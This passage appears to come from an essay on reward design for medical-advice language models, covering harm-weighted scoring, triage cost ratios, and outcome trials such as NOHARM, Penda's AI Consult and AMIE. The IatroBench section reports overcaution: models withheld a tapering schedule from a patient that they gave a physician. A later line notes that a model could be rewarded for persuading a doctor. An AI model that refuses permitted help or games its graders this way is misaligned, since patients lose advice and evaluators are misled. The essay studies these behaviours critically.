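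Guidelines also go out of date. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from children at high risk of allergy until age three. By 2017, after a large trial, American guidelines recommended introducing peanut to the highest-risk infants at four to six months. An answer giving the later advice would have lost marks under a rubric from 2000. Criteria therefore need a dated source, but two of the reusable criteria that Yang and colleagues derived from HealthBench refer only to the "latest clinical guidelines", so the grader has to identify those from memory. Zhao's links would show which criteria to review when a guideline is revised, although the team hasn't yet tested this on successive editions.

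Language models can't yet update the rubric on their own. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, they predicted a coming guideline revision with 37% to 40% accuracy, even though the trial results were already public. Updating the rubric also doesn't change a model trained on the old one, so the developer must retrain it or teach it to look up the current edition of the guideline.

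Current guidelines can also contradict one another. The conflict-detection study cites an analysis of advice on preventing heart disease, which sorted recommendations from different guidelines into 124 groups and found that only 44 were consistent. Some disagreements reflect differences between countries. Shen's team avoided those by keeping only American sources, but American sources can also conflict. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a Covid vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. Since May, the federal schedule had left the decision for healthy children to parents and their doctors. A reward based on either schedule would penalize a reply that followed the other.

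The reward could instead give credit to a reply that says the two bodies differ, explains why, and helps the parent decide. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, has separate criteria for agreeing with guidelines and for handling evidence that is still changing. A model rewarded this way might learn to say "authorities differ" about everything. To discourage this, a developer can limit the credit to questions where the rubric cites both conflicting passages, and subtract points when a reply invents a disagreement.

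## Weighting errors by the harm they could do

A reply to the parent of the feverish baby might leave out a reminder about fluids, or it might tell the parent of a six-week-old to wait until morning. The first mistake will usually do little harm, but the second could kill the baby. If a reward counts each as one missed recommendation, training will fix whichever is easier to fix.

The fifth proposal penalizes each mistake according to the harm it could do. Med-PaLM's scales and HealthBench's points can also reflect harm, but neither measures every mistake on a common scale.

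A common scale of harm also makes the main value judgement explicit. Parents, doctors and regulators can debate whether a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, but they can't realistically debate the points on each of HealthBench's criteria. Doctors already work with such judgements. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, point out that protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks are designed to accept false alarms so that doctors miss fewer real cases.

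### The cost ratio

Suppose a model can give the parent only two kinds of advice, to go to hospital or to stay at home. Let p be the probability that the baby needs emergency care. An unnecessary trip costs 1, a missed emergency costs R, and correct advice costs nothing. R is the cost ratio. The expected costs are

staying at home: p × R

going to hospital: (1 − p) × 1

Going is the better advice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

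p > 1 / (1 + R)

| Cost ratio R | Send the baby to hospital if the probability of an emergency exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

If two physicians both put the probability at 12%, the one who sets R at 5 should advise keeping the baby at home, and the one who sets it at 10 should send the family in. A model can therefore give bad advice because it misjudges the probability or because it applies the wrong ratio, and the two faults need different fixes.

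### Harm scores for real consultations

Most medical advice involves more than one decision, so a harm-based score has to cover many possible actions. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the most thorough score of this kind, which they revised in 2026. They started with electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist, who answers from the patient's record. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details that might identify a patient. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

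Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians helped reduce the proposals to 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option from 1 to 9. The scale combines an established method for judging whether benefits outweigh harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Possible harm | Weight |
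|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaving the action out | severe | 24 |
| 8 | leaving it out | moderate | 8 |
| 7 | leaving it out | mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | neither | none assigned | 1/3 |
| 3 | recommending it | mild | 1 |
| 2 | recommending it | moderate | 8 |
| 1 | recommending it | severe | 24 |

Leaving out needed advice is a harm of omission, and giving advice that the patient should not have received is a harm of commission. The score combines the two through precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of the answer's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer included. The final score, called F1, is

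F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented case, four appropriate actions are rated 9, 8, 7 and 7, and their weights total 34. Answer A includes all of them except the one rated 9. Answer B includes only the one rated 9, plus a mildly inappropriate test. Weighting lowers A's score from 0.86 to 0.45, because its recall falls to 10/34, and raises B's from 0.33 to 0.81.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Recommending nothing would have led to such an error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than that, though its rate was still two-thirds as high.

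Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some were probably less dangerous than their "severe" label suggests. The automated grader, which agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician reading the answer might have supplied anyway, though a patient might not.

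The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, although some physicians never used it. Physicians who used AI still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's own. A harm-based reward credits a recommendation for appearing in the text, even though the recommendation prevents harm only if somebody acts on it.

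### The harm in saying too little

A reward that penalises only dangerous statements gives a refusal full marks. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) therefore scores harm from omission (0 to 4) separately from harm from commission (0 to 3) on 60 invented scenarios. It also weights omission scores by urgency, from 1.0 where caution is the right answer to 4.0 for most emergencies.

In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. Their psychiatrist has retired, their next appointment is six weeks away, their family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and they have ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so they ask how to reduce the dose. In all five graded replies, Anthropic's Claude Opus refused to give a schedule, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked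 about the same situation, Claude gave a schedule every time. The average omission score was 2.0 for the patient and 0.2 for the psychiatrist.

The refusal is easier to defend than those scores suggest because, according to Gringras's own reference answer, ten days is too short to stop safely. But all five models he could compare withheld more from patients than from doctors overall, by an average of 0.38 points in the main evaluation and 0.22 when a different model did the scoring. These figures don't show how often chatbots withhold advice in ordinary use, since Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models.

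He compares the cause to defensive medicine. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practised it, for example by ordering unneeded tests to avoid lawsuits. If training punishes harmful statements heavily but harmful silence barely at all, an unsure model will do best by refusing to answer.

Adding an omission scale doesn't guarantee that a grader will detect omissions. Among 551 responses that the main evaluation marked as harmful omissions, a second grader with a simpler rubric found no omission harm in 477. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras blames the rubric, which gives at most 1 point of omission harm to a refusal that directs the person to help they can use, so a better grader would have made the same mistake.

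### ChatGPT Health and its unstated priorities

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and remarks such as a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

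The model under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged in 65% of responses for people who could have stayed at home, mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to only four case descriptions, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. In one asthma case, its response mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, which is an early sign that breathing is failing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

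OpenAI objected to the test's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required a single recommendation from a single message.

Independent researchers found some support for this objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same cases to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, under-triage was 17% with the original instructions. It was 50% when the patient wrote naturally and the model answered in prose, and 21% when the model had to answer the same message with one letter.

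Every prose answer that counted as a miss fell into the 24-to-48-hour category. Many told the patient to seek care that day, or to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. A physician who reviewed a sample also disagreed that the asthma case clearly required emergency care. These results weaken the 52% figure, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe in ordinary use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the service itself, and neither study let a patient answer the model's questions.

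Yamin's team investigated whether the model behind the service failed to recognise emergencies or gave the wrong relative weights to missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers shows which relative weights best explain a model's choices. For example, a model that usually refers patients only when the probability is above 50% behaves as though both errors were equally harmful.

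The models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, distinguished emergencies from other cases very well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the higher probability to the emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. The other models shown caught 94% to 100% of emergencies but unnecessarily sent 12% to 28% of other patients there.

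When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the under-triage happens because the model isn't told how serious one error is relative to the other.

A lower threshold alone should bring more false alarms as well as more correct referrals. An improvement without extra false alarms therefore suggests that the model had been using its own estimates inconsistently. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms. They also couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions and the tested version is no longer available.

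Models differed in how well they followed a stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed its behaviour. A developer could train models to follow the ratio more accurately by varying R from case to case, stating it in the prompt, and rewarding the advice using the same R.

### Putting severity into training

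GRPO's normalization can remove the ratio between the penalties for the two errors. Suppose this ratio, R, is 10, and half the answers in a group say "go" and half say "stay". If the baby has an emergency, "go" earns 0 and "stay" earns −10. The average is −5 and the standard deviation is 5, so "go" gets an advantage of +1 and "stay" gets −1. If the baby is well, "go" earns −1 and "stay" earns 0, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages have opposite signs in the two cases but the same size, so the tenfold difference in penalties has no effect on them.

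When messages look alike, the model will then learn to send people to hospital only if more than half of those messages are emergencies, as though R were 1. A developer can restore the ratio by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by showing the model emergencies ten times as often. Harm weights still matter when answers to one case differ in several ways, because they determine whether a thorough but dangerous answer scores higher than a brief, safe one.

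Severity can also determine which question a model asks next. Suppose a third of messages like the parent's concern newborns, who have a 30% chance of an emergency, and the rest concern older babies, who have a 3% chance. The overall chance is then 12%. With R at 5, the best advice without further facts is to stay at home, at an expected loss of 0.60. If the model asks the baby's age, it can send only the newborns to hospital, which reduces the expected loss by 0.27, to 0.33.

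Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, used this reasoning in August to train Qwen3-4B to question simulated patients, each with one of nine similar diseases. The penalty for a wrong diagnosis ranges from 1 for the mildest disease to 3 for the most severe. A program picks the question that should reduce the expected penalty most, averaged over the possible answers, and the model learns to imitate its choice. A separate program makes the final diagnosis.

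| Training objective | Correct diagnoses | Severe diseases misdiagnosed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors cost the same | 91.3% | 6.9% | 2.51 |
| Severe errors cost more | 93.1% | 4.35% | 2.29 |

The two versions differed only in their penalties for errors, so this is good evidence that severity weights can help. Among the 667 test patients with more severe diseases, misdiagnoses fell from 46 to 29, and overall accuracy didn't drop. But the comparison used one training run for each version, and real patients aren't limited to nine diseases or a fixed list of 50 questions.

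A more ambitious reward comes from Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, an October study from Google. They used GRPO to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct first interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. After each interview, another model calculates

reward = 3 × clinical score − largest critical penalty − largest red-team penalty − technical penalties

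The clinical score runs from 0 to 1, and the final reward can't go below −6 or above 3. The critical penalties include 3.0 for recommending a treatment unsafe for the patient and 2.0 for inventing facts. The red-team penalties cover failures that difficult patients tend to provoke, including 2.0 for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for under-triage. Only the largest penalty in each group counts, because one mistake often triggers several.

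An excellent interview with a clinical score of 0.9 that under-triages a suicidal patient receives a reward of 2.7 − 1.5, or 1.2, the same as a poor but safe interview with a score of 0.4. If the excellent interview also misses a warning sign, its reward falls to 0.7, and the under-triage adds no further penalty. The sizes of the penalties are debatable too. Revealing the treatment plan too early carries a penalty of 2.0, more than failing to send someone in danger to urgent care.

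On 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, training reduced under-triage from 30.5% to 12.9%, unsafe treatments from 6.2% to 0.8%, and missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%. The penalties probably contributed, but the rest of the reward and the practice interviews could have too, and the study didn't train a version without penalties. Its three safety measures leave out over-triage, so some of the improvement may have come from sending more patients to urgent care.

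### Adding errors up or counting the worst

These designs differ in how they combine several errors. A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for every error. A worst-error rule, such as the one Schmidgall and colleagues apply within each group, subtracts only the largest penalty. A hard constraint, like *Doctor-R1*'s rule on violations, rejects any answer that contains a severe error. In this invented comparison, the penalty is 6 for a severe error and 2 for a moderate one.

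| Answer | Quality before penalties | Weighted sum | Worst error only | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, one severe error | 9 | 3 | 3 | rejected |
| B: good, three moderate errors | 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| C: thin, no errors | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C wins under the weighted sum, and B wins under the other two rules. If the penalty for a severe error fell from 6 to 4, A would score 5 and win under the weighted sum, because its thoroughness would outweigh the danger. The sum also penalises a mistake twice when two criteria describe it, but it does reward the model for correcting every error.

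A worst-error rule avoids double-counting errors, but it doesn't reward a model for fixing its smaller errors until it has fixed the largest. A hard constraint keeps dangerous answers from outscoring safe ones, but if every answer in a GRPO group breaks it, they all get the same score and the model can't learn which was least dangerous.

A sensible reward would probably combine these rules. It could use a short list of dangerous errors, such as telling a feverish newborn's parent to wait, and rank any answer containing one below every answer that contains none. A weighted sum could then rank the answers within each group, so the reward would still distinguish better answers from worse ones when all of them are dangerous.

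No such rule guarantees safe behaviour after training, because a model trained with a constraint can still break it. Schmidgall's team therefore also wants hard vetoes outside the model. A filter can block an unsafe prescription but can't make the model ask a question it missed, so they also propose checklists that prevent an interview from ending before the model has covered essential safety questions.

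### Choosing weights that people can defend

Critics can fairly call the weights arbitrary. Wu's team tried many combinations and chose 1:8:24 for mild, moderate and severe harm because these were the lowest weights that gave a stable ranking of the models. This method suits a comparison of models, but it doesn't establish that one severe harm is as bad as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. A reward needs weights that reflect what patients and physicians would accept.

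Leaving out the weights is also a choice, because it sets R at 1. R doesn't have to be exact, since changing it from 5 to 10 alters the advice only when the probability of an emergency is between 9% and 17%. Yamin's team argues that no ratio is right everywhere and suggests that each hospital state its own and use reviewed cases to find the threshold that best achieves it. Using reviewed cases would also help because the team found that most models' stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a stated 10% might not mean one case in ten. A public chatbot has no single hospital to consult, so its developer would have to choose a ratio and publish it.

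Noise in the severity labels is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy, so they count an error as severe only if all three physicians call it severe. Otherwise it counts as moderate, and its weight falls from 24 to 8. If each physician independently recognises a truly severe error 90% of the time, all three will do so only 73% of the time. That caution makes sense when researchers are accusing a product of causing severe harm, but in a reward it would systematically penalise dangerous errors too lightly. Averaging the three physicians' weights instead would give about 19 when two say severe and one says moderate.

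Weights also magnify mistakes in the labels. If the physician who questioned the asthma case was right, a reward with R at 10 would push the model strongly towards an unnecessary referral. The cases with the largest penalties should therefore get the most careful review.

Heavy penalties can also make a model too cautious. Suppose R is 100 and 1,000 babies each have a 2% chance of an emergency. Under the formula, all of them go to hospital, which catches about 20 emergencies and causes about 980 unnecessary trips. Many parents would accept that, but the well babies would also delay care for other patients, and a fixed penalty of 1 per trip doesn't reflect how that delay grows as the waiting room fills. The NOHARM ratings wouldn't correct this, because the physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, not money or pressure on hospitals.

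General-purpose models already show some of this caution. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while England's NHS symptom checker missed one. Both models also rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, while the symptom checker classified it correctly.

A reward can discourage excessive caution by penalizing needless referrals as well as missed emergencies, and by treating a refusal as a failure to give the advice the person needed. Under the NOHARM score, an answer that recommends nothing gets no credit, and one that sends a patient with a simple bladder infection to the emergency department gets a lower precision score.

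Better judgement of the probabilities can reduce both kinds of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, while xAI's Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and over-triaged 7.3%. Even ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, where a mistake would do the most harm.

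## Judging advice by what happens to the people who receive it

A harm-weighted reward penalises advice for the damage that physicians think it could do. A reward can instead depend on what actually happens to the patient. If the parent follows a reply and the baby recovers, the reward might be 1. If the baby ends up in intensive care with an infection that a doctor could have treated the night before, the reward might be 0, even if every physician who read the reply had approved of it.

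People ask for medical advice to get well or stay well. Ratings, checklists, diagnoses, guidelines and harm weights are all guesses about which answers will help them do that, and a guess can be wrong even when most physicians share it. A trial that counted allergies overturned the old advice on peanuts. Training a model on outcomes could in principle reveal such mistakes, so its graders' knowledge would not limit the model.

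An outcome also depends on things a checklist may omit, such as the distance to a hospital or a sentence that the parent misreads. A good recommendation that nobody follows still earns credit in the NOHARM score, but not in a reward based on outcomes.

### Why outcomes make a difficult reward

Advice about cholesterol may take decades to prevent a heart attack, but developers replace their models every few months. Even a result measured after a year would usually be about a model that few people still use.

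Most users never report back, and those who do aren't typical. A parent whose baby has recovered has little reason to write again, and one whose baby is in intensive care has more urgent concerns. If the developer counts silence as success, advice that was followed by the worst outcomes may receive the full reward.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, but a patient can follow only one of them, so only one answer in the group gets a result. The developer therefore has to compare different people, and sicker people ask different questions and get different advice. Suppose a model recommends hospital for babies with a 10% risk of serious illness and home care for those with a 0.5% risk. If hospital care halves the risk, 5% of the babies in hospital still become seriously ill, ten times the rate among those at home.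 A reward based on comparing these rates would teach the model to recommend home care.

Advice is also a small cause among many. The baby's age, the type of infection and the care at the hospital will usually matter more than one reply, so better advice may change the rate of serious events only slightly. Suppose it lowers the rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. The number of people a trial needs in each group is about

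n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the advice makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.002² ≈ 35,000

| Fall in the rate of the event | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | about 3,200 |
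| 1.0% to 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| 1.0% to 0.9% | about 148,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.08% | about 350,000 |

If only 40% of people report back, a trial that needs 35,000 results per group must enrol 87,500.

ChatGPT has more than enough users for such trials. But a trial only establishes which of two ways of advising people is better, and training has to score individual answers. Suppose one person gets the better advice and another the worse. About 98% of the time, both or neither will have the serious event. When their outcomes differ, the person with the better advice does better only 56% of the time. In the other 44%, GRPO would push the model just as hard in the wrong direction.

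### What people do with a chatbot's advice

The Oxford trial that produced the two headache messages measured people's decisions, which affect health more directly than the text of an answer does. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each one or two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, language models from 2024. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

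When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

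Much of the loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all the conversations, depending on the model.

People then failed to use many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an account by the researchers, adds that participants didn't always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. A physician grading the transcript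 might give the model credit for mentioning a brain bleed among other possibilities, while an outcome reward would give credit only if the person got help.

The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and a common objection is that the models are old. Today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubt that users will automatically benefit. Their doubt is reasonable, because the old models already recognised the conditions almost every time, so more medical knowledge could have added little. Asking better questions and giving clearer recommendations could have helped a great deal, though. Newer models may well have improved at both, but the trial can't show how much of the gap remains.

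StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the participants were also only pretending to be patients. Someone with a real headache can describe more than a written scenario contains and has a stronger reason to pay attention to the reply, though fear might make it harder to take in.

### Fewer errors in Kenya, but no clear gain in health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the officer fills it in. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one suggests a second look, and a red one is a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

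*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool.

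Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and its records showed who had come back.

| Patients who | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| did not feel better | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| saw a pharmacist | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| went to another clinic or hospital on their own | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| returned to Penda unexpectedly | 6.2% | 6.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. By the formula above, confirming a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 24,000 patients per group, and Penda had follow-up answers from fewer than 8,000. Only about 38.5% of patients answered the call. If those who didn't answer were unwell 0.3 percentage points more often with AI Consult than without it, the apparent benefit would disappear.

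*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger effort to measure outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. The study enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again assigned officers at random. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and kept trying every day if nobody answered. They lost touch with fewer than 1% of patients, so money and persistence can largely solve the problem of missing outcomes.

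The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering an adverse event. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officers didn't. But the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 with it and 585 without. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with an uncertainty range of 45% lower to 8% higher. A reward based on the unadjusted rates would have scored the tool as worse than no tool, even though the trial was randomised.

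Expert scores were more favourable. In a sample of 2,000 visits, physicians were clearly more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI Consult. Perhaps they gave credit for things that make little difference to recovery. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Infections and fevers were the most common diagnoses, and many of those clear up under almost any treatment, so the trial's size probably explains more of the gap between scores and outcomes than bad grading does.

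The outcomes also depended on whether officers followed the advice. Experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. An outcome reward would penalize the model when an officer ignored good advice. That would be partly fair, since a clearer alert might have persuaded more officers, but the model can't control how busy they are.

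Only 33 patients died or went into hospital during the trial. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the study.

An average can also hide large benefits to a few people. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who noticed an infant's heart murmur with the help of AI Consult. She says that without the tool she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If the tool helped one child in several thousand this much, the trial would almost certainly not have detected the benefit.

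### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested Google's AMIE with adult patients of a Boston clinic, who chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, however, the supervising physicians flagged one invented fact and clarified clinical points in five cases.

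Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians used 98 patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE had listed the correct diagnosis among its first seven possibilities in 90% of cases and first in 56%. This suggests a newer system that asks its own questions can get the facts many of the Oxford participants left out. But human supervisors were present, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier.

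Even the diagnoses were less certain than those in published case challenges. Tests such as scans or blood work confirmed only 46 of the 98. The rest relied on clinical judgement, in some cases because the complaint cleared up before tests were needed. AMIE tended to do better on these unconfirmed diagnoses. They may have been easier, but the clinicians had also received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, and it may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge AMIE. A model trained on such records could be rewarded for persuading the doctor.

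Records also miss some harms. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician thought AMIE's mention of lymphoma might have made a patient anxious. A chart review would probably count that conversation as a success if AMIE also listed the right diagnosis.

Randomised evidence on patients who use chatbots directly is still limited. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a trial that Google is running with the American healthcare provider Included Health. In mental health, *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 ChatGPT studies, of which 83% had no human participants and only three were controlled trials.

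Researchers often measure outcomes that are easier to assess than health. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a four-week pilot with 45 dialysis patients in South Korea. Patients whose chatbot used their own clinical details reported fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than patients with a general version, but neither need differed significantly between the personalised chatbot group and the standard care group. The researchers estimate that a full trial would need only 50 to 55 people per group, which makes this outcome attractive. But a patient can feel well informed after reading confident, mistaken advice, so a reward based on this measure could have the same weakness as lay ratings.

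### Signals that arrive sooner

Developers could look for signs of a good outcome in the days after a conversation, for example by having the chatbot ask the next morning how the baby is. Answers would arrive quickly, but only from parents willing to reply, and those who liked the chatbot may describe the baby's recovery more favourably. Satisfaction scores can also miss differences in the quality of care. In the Kenyan trial, patients' median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, although physicians preferred the care plans from officers with AI Consult. Patients couldn't see the tool or judge most of what it changed.

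Return visits show what people did, which makes them seem more objective, but a reward that penalised them could teach a model to recommend unnecessary antibiotics. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients who left with medicine felt their needs had been met, whether or not they needed the medicine. For a chatbot, return visits are even harder to interpret, since a trip to hospital might mean that the advice failed or that the parent wisely followed it.

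Simulated patients avoid the wait, and *ResidencyRL*, *TrustMed-RL* and the psychiatric intake study all train with them. Bean and colleagues tested how closely simulated users match real people by having a language model play the participants in the Oxford scenarios. In 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

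The simulated users also did well on different scenarios from the real users. This harms a reward more than a constant exaggeration would, because training depends on comparisons. When simulated users' accuracy in choosing an action was 10 percentage points higher on a scenario, real users' accuracy was only about 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. The simulated users also varied too little, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. A model trained only with such users may learn to help people who report their symptoms clearly and follow instructions.

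Human actors are more lifelike, and Google used them to test AMIE's care over several visits, but they work from a script. In the Boston clinic, two people wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for. An actor would do this only if the script called for it.

### What a usable outcome reward would need

The outcome should appear soon after the advice, vary enough between people to be informative, and measure health rather than the use of services. Blood sugar in people with diabetes nearly meets these criteria. A trial can detect a difference of half a standard deviation with about 63 people per group, compared with 35,000 for the rare event in the earlier example. Stanford HAI (2026) cites a year-long randomised trial of digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients, in 150 people with diabetes; 71% reached healthy blood sugar levels while reducing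 their medicines. No measure is as convenient for the feverish baby. The closest might be whether babies who needed urgent care received it in time, which someone would have to establish from medical records.

The developer would also need consent to follow people up, including those who stop using the chatbot. Phoning everyone, as the Kenyan researchers did, would be expensive, but automation could help. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge outcomes from such calls.

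A fair comparison requires assigning advice at random. Language models already do this to some extent, because two parents who send the same message may get different replies. If the developer records how likely each reply was, it can compare outcomes without mistaking differences in how sick the patients were for effects of the advice. Deliberate experiments would be ethical only when physicians consider both replies acceptable. Developers could still study many questions on which physicians disagree, but they couldn't test dangerous advice on people.

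Outcomes would probably work better as a check on other rewards than as a score for every answer. A developer could train one model on checklists and another on harm-weighted errors, then run a large trial to see whose users fare better. The developer could also give more points to the criteria that best predict recovery. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release data that would allow a first attempt at this. The data would include AI Consult's advice, patients' outcomes and the physicians' ratings of 2,000 visits. At the trial's overall failure rate, those visits would include only about 42 treatment failures, too few to set points reliably for many criteria.

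## Is disagreement among physicians noise or information?

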